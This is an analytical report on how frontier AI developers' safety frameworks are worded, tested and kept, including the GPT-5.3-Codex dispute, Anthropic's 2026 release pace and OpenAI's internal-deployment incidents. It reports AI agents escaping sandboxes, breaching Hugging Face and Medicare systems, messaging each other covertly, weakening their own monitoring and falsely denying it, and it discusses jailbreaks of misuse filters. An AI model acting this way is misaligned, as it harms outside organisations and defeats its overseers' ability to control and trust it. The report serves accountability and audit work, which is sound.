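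The release of GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, shows why a standard of this kind matters. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests, against one of the filters meant to stop misuse for hacking, and found six. The UK AI Security Institute found another in about ten hours, and with up to 200 attempts per request it worked on 78% of a set of forbidden requests. OpenAI reported all this publicly, decided that its testers' jailbreaks need not delay the release, and concluded that it had sufficiently minimised the risk. It may well have been right, since the filter was only one of several safeguards. But nothing in its public framework indicates how many jailbreaks would have been too many. The framework does commit OpenAI to identifying an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard. An auditor with access should ask what the threshold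 for this filter was, and whether OpenAI set it before the results came in.

Companies also tend to promise to develop safeguards later. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy described misuse safeguards for less dangerous models in detail, gave only broad outcomes for the next level, and specified nothing for the level after that. Within risk treatment, companies scored lowest on protection against losing control of a model, with a median of 6%. Google DeepMind, for instance, wrote that it was "actively researching approaches" to the most advanced form of this problem, a commitment that any ongoing research on it would satisfy.

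These scores measure what companies wrote, which may be better or worse than what they do. xAI, for example, promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, where such results usually appear. The researchers also checked whether a framework described a process, but not whether the process was any good, so a company could earn marks for a threshold it had set far too high. Companies lost marks for leaving subjects out as well as for loose wording, so a score of 18% does not mean that an outsider could test 18% of a framework's clauses.

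Scoring also takes judgment, and other assessors have ranked the companies differently. The website AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, though it looked at a wider range of conduct. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced. The study is good evidence that frameworks in general are vague, but a gap of a few points between two companies is weak evidence that one has a better framework.

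### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

GPT-5.3-Codex also led to a public argument over one line of OpenAI's framework. The model, released on February 5, 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity ability. OpenAI had no definite proof that the model had reached this threshold, but could not rule it out. The model had passed the marks OpenAI had set on all three of its hacking tests, and had succeeded in 80% of simulated attacks on computer networks, against 53% for the previous version.

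For each threshold, OpenAI's framework lists the danger in one column of a table and the required safeguards in the next. The safeguards for High cybersecurity include protection "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and internal deployment is the company's own use of the model. The concern is that a model with strong hacking skills might get around the monitoring and restrictions OpenAI uses to control it. But the danger column describes this risk as arising in "conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", which is the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

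Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported the argument that followed. The Midas Project read the line as requiring misalignment safeguards for any model with High cybersecurity ability. It claimed that OpenAI did not appear to have implemented them and had therefore violated SB 53, which allows fines for companies that break their own frameworks. OpenAI replied that the line applies only to models that also have long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. It had already given this reading in a system card note, which said that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous and would make the intended meaning more explicit in future versions.

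On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI very probably did not keep a commitment, and most of the evidence is in the system card. OpenAI had monitored internal use of its coding models for five months, but not in real time, so the monitoring could not stop a harmful action. The company conceded that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, the document in which it argues that its protections are sufficient. OpenAI could still argue that its internal use was not "large-scale", a term it never defined. That would be difficult, because it described its monitoring system as large-scale and as covering all internal use of Codex with standard tools.

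On OpenAI's reading, it broke the commitment only if the model had long-range autonomy. Nolan quotes a spokesperson who said that the model had shown none in substitute tests and that internal experts had confirmed this. But OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust test for this ability and no settled threshold. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI's reading therefore makes the commitment nearly untestable and does not show that the company kept it. OpenAI was also more cautious about hacking than about autonomy. It assumed that the model had High hacking ability because it could not rule this out, but it assumed that the model lacked autonomy even though it had no robust test to show this.

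The text favours the Midas Project's reading, though not overwhelmingly. The safeguards column contains no condition about autonomy. An appendix to the framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability", with autonomy tests as evidence, among the arguments OpenAI can use to show that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient. That argument would be an odd inclusion if models without autonomy were already exempt. The more natural reading is that OpenAI could have relied on the model's lack of autonomy but had to demonstrate it in a Safeguards Report. OpenAI's reading is supported by the wording of the danger column and by a separate table that suggests a misalignment report for models that combine long-range autonomy with High ability in any area.

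Several outsiders saw no ambiguity, including Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, and, according to Gallagher, the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler. But they all commented after the dispute had begun. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is better evidence because it appeared in April 2025, before any model had reached the threshold. It says the line "probably" requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use.

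The five-part test would have exposed the problem at that point. The trigger is unclear about autonomy and scale. The deadline is also unclear, because the biology row requires misuse safeguards "before external deployment", while the disputed cybersecurity line uses only the word "for". The evidence is an internal report that outsiders may never see in full. To settle the dispute now, an auditor should ask for documents from before February 2026 that show how OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviews safeguards, understood the line. A memo from mid-2025 that mentions the autonomy condition would support OpenAI's account of what it meant. If the condition first appears in documents from the week of the release, OpenAI probably came up with that reading to justify the release.

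The question soon came up again when Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported in July that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguard. OpenAI's rewrite of the framework gives it a chance to settle the meaning. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which now serves as OpenAI's framework under California law, has no equivalent line. It promises to tailor safeguards to a model's abilities "as appropriate", so critics would have less text to point to if the same thing happened again.

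### Which vagueness uncertainty can justify

Companies have some good reasons for loose wording, and the best is that the science is young. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that unexpected complexity at each new level of ability makes it hard to be as rigorous as aviation or nuclear power. Nobody knows what rate of successful jailbreaks would keep the chance of a catastrophe below one in a million, so a company that published such a figure would be making it up. A company also can't describe in detail the safeguards for a kind of model that nobody has built. The SaferAI scores are consistent with this defence, since even the best existing answers on analysing and evaluating risk add up to less than a third of the available marks.

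A reader can distinguish unavoidable vagueness from avoidable vagueness by asking what the company would have to discover before it could be more precise. To define "acceptable risk" precisely, the company would have to learn a great deal about how attacks succeed and how often people attempt them. It could make "we may consult experts" precise without any new research, by deciding whether it will consult them, who will arrange it and by when.

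Even where the science is missing, a company can commit to what it will do in the meantime. In 2025, OpenAI had not yet worked out safeguards for a model with "Critical" cybersecurity ability, the level above High, so it promised in the *Preparedness Framework* to halt further development until it had specified them. OpenAI has since said it could not rule out this level of ability in its Astra model, so an auditor can ask when OpenAI specified those safeguards and whether development stopped until then. A company can also decide in advance what to assume when a test gives no clear answer. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. If the framework had contained the same rule for long-range autonomy, the lack of a robust test would have been a reason to apply the safeguards.

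Secrecy only partly excuses vague safeguard commitments. A company has good reason not to publish the exact requests that its filter misses, and OpenAI withholds parts of its Safeguards Report that could help attackers. But if secrecy were the main cause of vague wording, companies would be vaguest about how they protect their models from theft, and the best of them are more precise about this than about preventing misuse. Stelling and colleagues gave Amazon, which names the encryption standards it uses, 74% for its security measures, while no company got more than 40% for its misuse safeguards. The researchers suggest that security teams can draw on established standards, which misuse safeguards still lack. A company can also publish its commitment and show the sensitive details only to an auditor, and naming the person who must approve a safeguard gives attackers little help.

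Precise rules can also be badly chosen, as xAI's honesty limit may have been if the test was unsuitable for a coding model. Gallagher cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who argued that SB 53 may be better for not prescribing standards, because the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to choose the best ones. That is a good reason to keep technical details out of a statute, which is slow to change, but it hardly justifies vagueness in a company's own policy, which the company can correct whenever it likes, provided it explains the correction.

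A more serious worry is that a company will be tempted to find that a model falls just short of a threshold that would trigger burdensome requirements. Karnofsky said that Anthropic's older policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to reach such findings, although he did not think the company had made unreasonable ones. Looser wording doesn't remove this pressure. The company can still give in to it when interpreting the rule, and outsiders then have even less to check.

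OpenAI could make its clause about outside experts breakable, while keeping most of its freedom, by writing: "Before we release a model that reaches a new risk tier, the Head of Preparedness will obtain a written review of its safeguards from an outside expert, or will publish the reason for not doing so within 30 days of release." OpenAI would still choose the expert and the method, and could skip the review if it had a good reason. The disputed cybersecurity line needs an even smaller change. OpenAI has to state whether the requirement depends on long-range autonomy, how much internal use counts as large-scale, and what it will assume when its tests are inconclusive.

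## Comparing the time for testing with the time to release

Keeping even a precise promise to test a model takes time. Testers have to build tasks, run them, try to draw out the model's full ability and review what it did. Outside experts need access, executives need to weigh the results, and somebody has to write the system card. More staff and computers speed up some of this work, but a laboratory study with human volunteers takes about as long no matter how many engineers the company hires.

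Suppose a developer allows six weeks between finishing a model and releasing it: four for tests, one for review and one for writing. Training overruns by three weeks, but the launch date doesn't change. The developer can cut the tests short, which tends to make a model look safer than it is, because drawing out a model's full ability takes time. It can start testing an earlier version, but then the results describe a model that customers will never use. Or it can publish the system card after the launch, which leaves the tests intact but prevents outsiders from checking them until the model is in wide use.

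### Anthropic's calendar for 2026

Anthropic launched one or two new models at least thirteen times between February 5 and November 9, 2026. Several of the dates below come from Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) and Claude Marketplaces (2026), a site that follows the company's products.

| Launch | Model | Days since the previous launch | In the August risk report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 5 | Opus 4.6 | | Yes |
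| Feb 17 | Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | Yes |
| Apr 7 | Mythos Preview (selected organisations only) | 49 | Yes |
| Apr 16 | Opus 4.7 | 9 | Yes |
| May 28 | Opus 4.8 | 42 | Yes |
| June 9 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 | Yes |
| June 30 | Sonnet 5 | 21 | Yes |
| Between July 15 and Aug 9 | Opus 5 | 40 or fewer | No |
| Sept 1 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 23 or more | No |
| September | Opus 5.5 | 26 or fewer | No |
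| Sept 28 | Sonnet 5.5 | 26 or fewer | No |
| Oct 7 | Haiku 5.5 | 9 | No |
| Nov 9 | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 33 | No |

The average gap between launches was about 23 days. Anthropic can test several models at once, so it had longer than that to test most of them. The figure is a better measure of how often the same testers and executives faced another launch. Anthropic's strongest models came further apart, with gaps of 61, 63, 84 and 69 days between Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2.

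Anthropic's current policy sets no interval for tests, but it requires a risk report every three to six months. Each report may describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication. The first report came out in February. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives August 14 as the publication date of the second, which covered the period to July 15. Anthropic therefore used nearly all of the six months and all 30 days. As *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out, Opus 5 came out after July 15, so the report left out a model that customers were already using.

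On July 15, the 30-day allowance had been in place for a week. Under version 3.0 of the policy, as GovAI quotes it, the reports covered "all publicly deployed models", which on a natural reading would have included Opus 5. When Anthropic added the allowance in version 3.4, it explained that it wanted the reports to be more thorough than system cards without having to work in recent changes at short notice. That is a fair reason, since a careful report on the situation in July is probably more useful than a rushed one that runs to August. But thezvi remarks that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier and now seems long.

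A report can be 30 days out of date when it is published and then remain the latest one for six months, so just before the next one is published, it describes the company as it was seven months earlier. At the 2026 pace, that is about nine launches. By early December, there had already been six launches since the August report's coverage date.

Anthropic has a rule to fill this gap, which it refined in May 2026. If it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model without waiting for the next risk report. For a model used only inside the company, it has 30 days after determining that the model may pose significantly greater risks. Anthropic itself judges whether a model meets either threshold. Because the 30 days run from the determination rather than from first use, a slow assessment pushes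 the deadline back. An auditor should ask for the dates of first use, determination and publication.

For public releases, the record looks good. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is dated September 1, the day of the launch. It describes tests that the company ran before the launch, and reports that METR's outside testing was consistent with Anthropic's assessment of the model's AI research abilities. But publishing the card on launch day gives outsiders no chance to object beforehand. An auditor should find out how many days METR had for testing and whether it tested the final version.

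Outside review of a whole risk report is slower. Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it, and the company asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Their comments may come 37 days after the board got the report, which is longer than the average gap between launches. Anthropic is not obliged to wait for them. The company says it will try to work towards finishing outside review before the board's review, and may require this later.

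Anthropic also saves time by testing weaker models less. Anthropic (2026) explains on its Transparency Hub, a page of model summaries, that it drew several conclusions about Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 from its results for the stronger Opus 5.5. It tested Haiku's knowledge of biological weapons with automated tests only, leaving out the trials with human experts and participants. This is sensible, and Haiku's launch nine days after Sonnet 5.5 would be hard to explain without it. But a small model isn't weaker at everything. On part of one test, predicting the properties of RNA sequences, Haiku 5.5 beat both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic looked into this, found that Haiku struggled to put those predictions to use, and classified it below the higher threshold. A company that relied entirely on results from its larger models would not have run the test, and so would not have known there was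 anything to look into.

### What rushed testing has looked like

Comparing dates would have revealed only one of the lapses that Anthropic disclosed in October 2024, the three-day delay. That delay was probably useful, since Anthropic reported that its teams used the extra days to draw out more of the models' ability.

Leaving two techniques out of some of the tests was a more serious lapse. One was best-of-N sampling, in which testers let a model attempt a task several times and keep the best result. If a model succeeds in 20% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that it succeeds at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A tester who allows one attempt will usually see a failure, even though a criminal who keeps trying and can recognise a right answer will usually get one. The other technique was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model is made to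 reason step by step. Anthropic judged it unlikely that it had underestimated its models by much. To check a claim like that, an auditor needs lists of the techniques the testers planned to use and those they actually used.

At OpenAI, staff and outside testers complained about short testing times. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the company had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers who once had months to test a new model now had days. The same month, METR wrote that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time. Both newspapers relied largely on anonymous sources, and none of the three accounts shows what longer testing would have found. METR's account is the most useful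 to an auditor because it comes from a named tester describing its own work.

It is easier to prove that a document was late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published its model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 without a card that July and published one in August. In the weeks before each card appeared, customers had only the company's word that it had tested the model. A late card doesn't prove that the tests were late, and it breaks a promise only if the company had promised the card by a certain date.

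OpenAI's pace in early 2026 was similar to Anthropic's. It released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, GPT-5.4 four weeks later and GPT-5.5 seven weeks after that. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broad range of tests and its work with outside testers. The grade was still only a C+. The institute also advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of using a model internally before its staff use it widely, "rather than after". If the institute is right about the order of events, some of those tests came too late to affect the decision they were supposed to inform. (Outside assessors have trouble keeping up too. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3 and published in July, by which time Anthropic had launched Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.)

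### Ways of releasing fast without testing less

A developer can release a model in stages. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations, and 63 days later released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported that the company attributed the planned wider release to "swift progress" on safeguards. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company released the model "both safely and quickly" partly by setting its filters broadly, accepting that they would sometimes block harmless requests. The filters were triggering in fewer than 5% of sessions.

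A broad filter is quicker to build than an accurate one, so users had more requests refused because of the haste. This seems to me the best answer to the claim that speed must reduce safety, but it only applies to misuse. A filter on customers' requests doesn't help if the worry is that a model has aims of its own and staff are already using it to write the company's code.

A staged release may also never reach its last stage. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had a stronger internal model that it did not plan to release, although it was not slowing development broadly.

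Automation can shorten the tests. Anthropic, for example, has an automated in-house search for ways around its weapons filters. To evaluate the search, Anthropic compared its findings with those of bug bounties that ran from April 20 to September 11. In those 144 days the company launched five times. People working at that speed can't search each new model before its release, but an automated system might. The company has to keep checking whether the system finds the attacks that a person would think of, and that again takes people and time.

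### OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026

A company can also slow down, as OpenAI did after one of its unreleased models breached Hugging Face's systems. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety. The word "pause" covered several things, which readers can tell apart using OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and its September post on Astra. Most concern *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model improves by earning rewards.

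| Work | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research clusters with the ability to execute code or use internet tools | Stopped immediately after the breach; a limited form returned fairly quickly, and the rest case by case |
| Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Paused for two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Held back until August 28 |
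| Many other tasks involving Astra | Still paused on August 18, until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems |
| Smaller training runs and evaluations | Continued under stricter controls after the two weeks, though OpenAI was still holding back some experimental runs on September 1 |

OpenAI did not mention stopping pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. It spent much of the time rebuilding the environments where it trains and tests models, including how they are isolated from the internet and monitored. This work was useful, but it is not the same as giving testers more time with a finished model.

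The dates matter because OpenAI promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified the safeguards. On August 7, OpenAI announced that Astra might be such a model, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the safeguards were in place. But OpenAI later described the two-week pause as a response to the Hugging Face incident, and it didn't give the pause's start and end dates in either post. If the pause was over by August 7, it can't have been how OpenAI kept this commitment.

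By August 18, some Astra training was running under the new controls. This was consistent with the promise if OpenAI had specified the safeguards by then, and probably a breach if it had not. Comparing the dates when each Astra run stopped and restarted with the date when someone approved the safeguards would show which.

The Astra case also shows that short tests are sometimes enough to find a danger. OpenAI reached its August 7 conclusion after evaluations "over the past few days", and then took until September 1 to confirm that the model met the threshold. A few days of testing are rarely enough to rule out a danger, so an auditor should worry much more about a short test that found no danger than about one that did.

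### Whether speed is the cause

Fast releases may only expose problems that a company already has, such as too few testers or testers whom nobody has to listen to. Anthropic's history gives some support to this view. In 2024 its main releases came 108 and 124 days apart, which is slow by 2026 standards, and it still left basic techniques out of its tests. Its teams were struggling to meet a deadline set by the policy itself, which required testing every three months. The Next Web describes a longer lapse, in which the company ran contractors' conversations with its bioweapon filters off for eleven months. The lapse lasted through many launches, so no single launch can explain it.

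Companies' written frameworks also often give safety roles little authority. Of the twelve companies whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored, only Anthropic documented a position similar to an executive risk officer, and seven scored 0% for internal audit. The researchers note that such roles help stop commercial pressure from overriding safety in other dangerous industries. Testers who can't move a launch date get only the time left before it, and a slower schedule would give them more time without letting them delay the launch.

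However, a safety assessment can fall behind releases without anyone being careless or powerless. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), published in October 2025, assessed the danger that the company's models might act against human wishes. It had four authors, two internal reviewers and an independent review by METR, and Anthropic produced it for practice, before its policy required such a report. Yet it described the models deployed as of that summer, and because careful review took months, Anthropic had released Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 by the time the report came out.

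Speed alone therefore seems enough to make reports out of date. For a company to cut a test short, somebody must also have known that the test was unfinished and either could not or would not delay the launch. More staff would help with some of the testing but would not give anyone the power to delay a launch.

An auditor can look for that power in the launch records. For each model, the company should be able to produce the planned launch date, the date it settled on the final version, the start and end of each test and the version tested, the date of approval, and the actual launch date. The auditor can then count how many launches were delayed, as Astra's was, because a test was unfinished or had gone badly. If a company has launched a dozen models without a delay, its testers may always have finished in time, and the test dates will show whether they did.

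## Finding out how models are used inside the company

Launch records omit models that a company uses internally but never releases. A check tied to releases would miss Anthropic's unreleased "Model 2", for example. Such models have no release date by which testing must be finished. They usually have no system card either, so outsiders have nothing to compare with the framework.

The model used inside the company can also be more powerful and have fewer safeguards than the one customers get. Developers switch off some safeguards when they test for dangerous abilities, because a model that refuses to hack will fail a hacking test however skilled it is. In the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI ran its models without the filters it puts on its products, and let some of them reason for far longer than any customer could. Research can also involve many more *agents*, copies of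 a model that carry out tasks on their own. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics.

After the breach, OpenAI measured how readily its models attacked systems outside their task. The rate of attacks could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT users get. An accurate system card for a well-behaved product may therefore give readers little information about how the same model behaves in the company's research cluster.

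### The argument of *AI Behind Closed Doors*

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, described the general problem in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). A very capable model can speed up its developer's own research, so the developer will use it internally first and may keep it there for a long time. But most rules and safety checks apply when a company offers a product to the public. Outsiders may therefore know least about a model when it is furthest ahead of other models.

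Apollo warned that a model with its own aims might help build its successors and pass those aims on, while the research moved too fast for people to check. It also warned that a few people in one company might gain enormous power from a system nobody outside knew existed. Apollo recommended that developers extend their frameworks to internal use, decide which staff may use a model and for what, and tell governments about their most capable internal systems.

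Developers reasonably reply that researchers can't study a model without running it, and that a full safety review of every experimental version would slow down safety research along with everything else. A company also knows who its employees are and can dismiss them, which it can't do with the public. This largely answers worries about misuse by staff, but it helps little when the model does something nobody asked for, because the employee running the test may not notice.

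The events of 2026 greatly strengthened Apollo's case for letting outsiders see more. An internal model harmed another company, and the model's developer took a week to realise. Apollo's fear that an internal model will corrupt the next generation still depends mostly on reasoning about where the technology is heading. The models weren't trying to shape their successors, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to automated graders.

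### The Hugging Face incident, decision by decision

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI models left their test environment and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. The other, a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, was responsible for most of the intrusion. OpenAI's August technical report shows what people at the company knew at each point and what they decided.

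| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to, and an agent exchanging messages with others through an internal service | The report mentions no response |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
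| July 5 | After the internal service failed, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it | They took the service offline and, over two days, closed the routes they knew about |
| July 7 | The leaders responsible for incidents had not grasped the significance of the agents' messages | Hacking tests resumed |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face disclosed that an intruder had broken in | OpenAI got in touch as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected its own data |
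| July 19–20 | A new alert led to evidence that OpenAI's agents might be the intruder | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI went public on July 21. The intrusion had taken place between July 11 and July 13.

The decision of June 27 is easier to defend than it sounds, because the responders correctly traced the alert about suspicious network activity to a test in which OpenAI had asked models to hack. Signs of hacking alone were no reason to stop that test. But the responders had also found that the agents were using an internal service to communicate and to move through the network, which was not part of the test. They needed to ask whether the agents were attacking only what OpenAI had given them to attack, and they already had evidence that the agents were not.

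The restart on July 7 is the hardest to excuse. Staff had just discovered a serious compromise, and they responded as a security team normally would, by repairing the service and reporting the flaw to the software's maker. They resumed the tests a day after that report, and within about another day agents were on the internet again by a different route.

The repair had dealt with the software, but the prototype had trained during the weeks when the unintended access was available. OpenAI's later review found that the model had probed its surroundings increasingly often during part of that training. Nobody had that review on July 7, but somebody at the company knew about the sightings in May, and others had investigated the alert in June. Together with the July compromise, the sightings and the alert would have suggested a problem with the models' behaviour as well as with one piece of software.

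OpenAI partly accepts this criticism, writing that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". It also estimates that its newer monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported more bluntly that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Axios' account seems fair for June and July, but for May it depends on whether the team that saw the behaviour told anyone who could have acted.

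Outsiders can't easily check OpenAI's account of the decisions it made before the tests resumed on July 7. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to examine only July 7 to July 13. The two organisations spoke to staff, received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and published 91 pages, but the public account of the earlier decisions comes from OpenAI alone. An assessor should ask for the original messages and incident tickets from late May, June 27 and July 5.

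Comparing a company's first statement about an incident with its last is also useful. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The August report shows that the July 19 alert concerned activity in OpenAI's own systems. Staff linked it to Hugging Face only the next day, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. The first statement was defensible, but anyone who read it alone would have thought that OpenAI's detection worked much better than it did.

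### Whether OpenAI broke its framework

The Preparedness Framework then in force tied most of its requirements to release. The disputed line about "large-scale internal deployment" was one exception. A clearer one was the Critical level, where OpenAI required safeguards "irrespective of deployment plans". OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published two days after the first sightings, covers internally deployed models only in some cases.

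The prototype might not fall under any of these rules. Only a small number of staff used it, so OpenAI can argue that its use was not large-scale. Yet Forlini reports that METR and Redwood counted 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages without permission, 700 of which later took part in the attack. The framework doesn't specify whether to count people or agents, so in a case like this one, nobody can test whether OpenAI kept its commitment on internal deployment.

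The Critical rule is easier to test. When OpenAI classified Astra in September, it described a Critical model as one that can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. What happened in July looks a lot like that, though one could argue otherwise because hundreds of agents worked together with a great deal of computing power, and the systems they entered may not amount to "many". OpenAI calls Astra the first model it has classified as Critical, so it has not given the prototype that classification.

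However, the duty begins when a model reaches the threshold, whether or not the company has noticed. If the prototype had reached it, OpenAI failed to keep a commitment without knowing it. That is quite possible. Constantin reports that monitoring was not running on the model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. An assessor should ask whether anyone compared the prototype with the Critical threshold before July, and whether anyone has since.

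Most of the gap was ineffective compliance, judging by the public evidence. OpenAI isolated its tests, a tool raised alerts and on-call staff investigated them, but the models still got out. I have found no sign that the company withdrew a relevant commitment beforehand.

OpenAI can fairly argue that it broke no promise over the prototype, because it had never promised to guard every research model like a product. That does not excuse the framework, which let a model avoid most of the requirements simply because nobody planned to sell it. The argument also does not apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could buy and which OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards.

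### Medicare and the other published cases

The Hugging Face case became public soon after OpenAI understood it, but a case in Australia took much longer. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not hear about it until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

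OpenAI may have known about the access in June and kept quiet, or it may not have noticed until much later. The second explanation is plausible because OpenAI searched the records of millions of past runs for signs of misbehaviour after the July incident. The earliest document in which anybody at OpenAI identified the access would help show which explanation is right. If it dates from September, OpenAI told the government promptly but had been unaware of the breach for about three months.

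OpenAI has since proposed a standard for such notices. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote that developers should have a legal duty to send "prompt written notice" to affected organisations. The duty would apply when a model gets past an organisation's security without permission and materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information. He published the proposal on September 9, after the Medicare delay, so the delay did not violate it. As a commitment, it would also need a deadline and would have to specify whether that deadline is counted from the breach or from its discovery.

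A week later, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* explained how the company would disclose such cases and published six, all from the previous six months. By October 16 OpenAI had published 19, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that California's law did not require OpenAI to report even the Hugging Face breach, because the law covers only incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic harm.

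Some later cases are a problem for a company that relies on monitoring. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that OpenAI agents had twice taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

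OpenAI responded much faster to an incident on September 20 than it had in the summer, when it needed weeks to understand what its agents were doing. According to 日本時事新聞, an agent in training got limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person started checking three minutes later. Staff stopped the work after two and a half hours, and OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models until October 1.

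But two and a half hours is longer than OpenAI had led people to expect. Its August report described a new rule under which its safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity if they receive an urgent alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. If the September alert was of that kind, the teams exceeded the limit by about two hours. OpenAI would then have broken a commitment, though a fairly small one, and outsiders can spot this only because OpenAI published the times.

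Other developers have had similar failures. KQED reports that in April a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to get out of an isolated system and send a message. The model succeeded and then also reached the wider internet. According to Constantin, Anthropic disclosed in July that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly. Axios reports that Meta has also admitted its models broke into real systems during testing before release.

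When KQED looked in late July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed such escapes. Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral had not, and neither had Meta at that point. A developer that has published no cases may have well-behaved models, but it may also monitor them poorly or prefer not to disclose what it finds. Ranking companies by how many incidents they publish would penalize the ones that search hardest.

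A better measure is how a company looks for incidents and what it does with those it finds. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a case for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group decides when people disagree. An assessor should ask for the proposals the group turned down and the reasons.

### What the frameworks cover now

The three best-known frameworks all contain some duties for internal models, but different events trigger them.

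| Framework | What triggers a duty for internal models | What the developer must then do | What an assessor should establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | A model reaches the Critical level or, on the stricter reading, has High cybersecurity ability and large-scale internal use | Put safeguards in place | Who classifies research prototypes, and when |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4) | Anthropic determines that an internal model may pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly | Publish an analysis within 30 days | How long staff had used the model before that determination |
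| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.0) | A large internal deployment of a model with advanced AI research abilities | Carry out a safety review | What counts as large |

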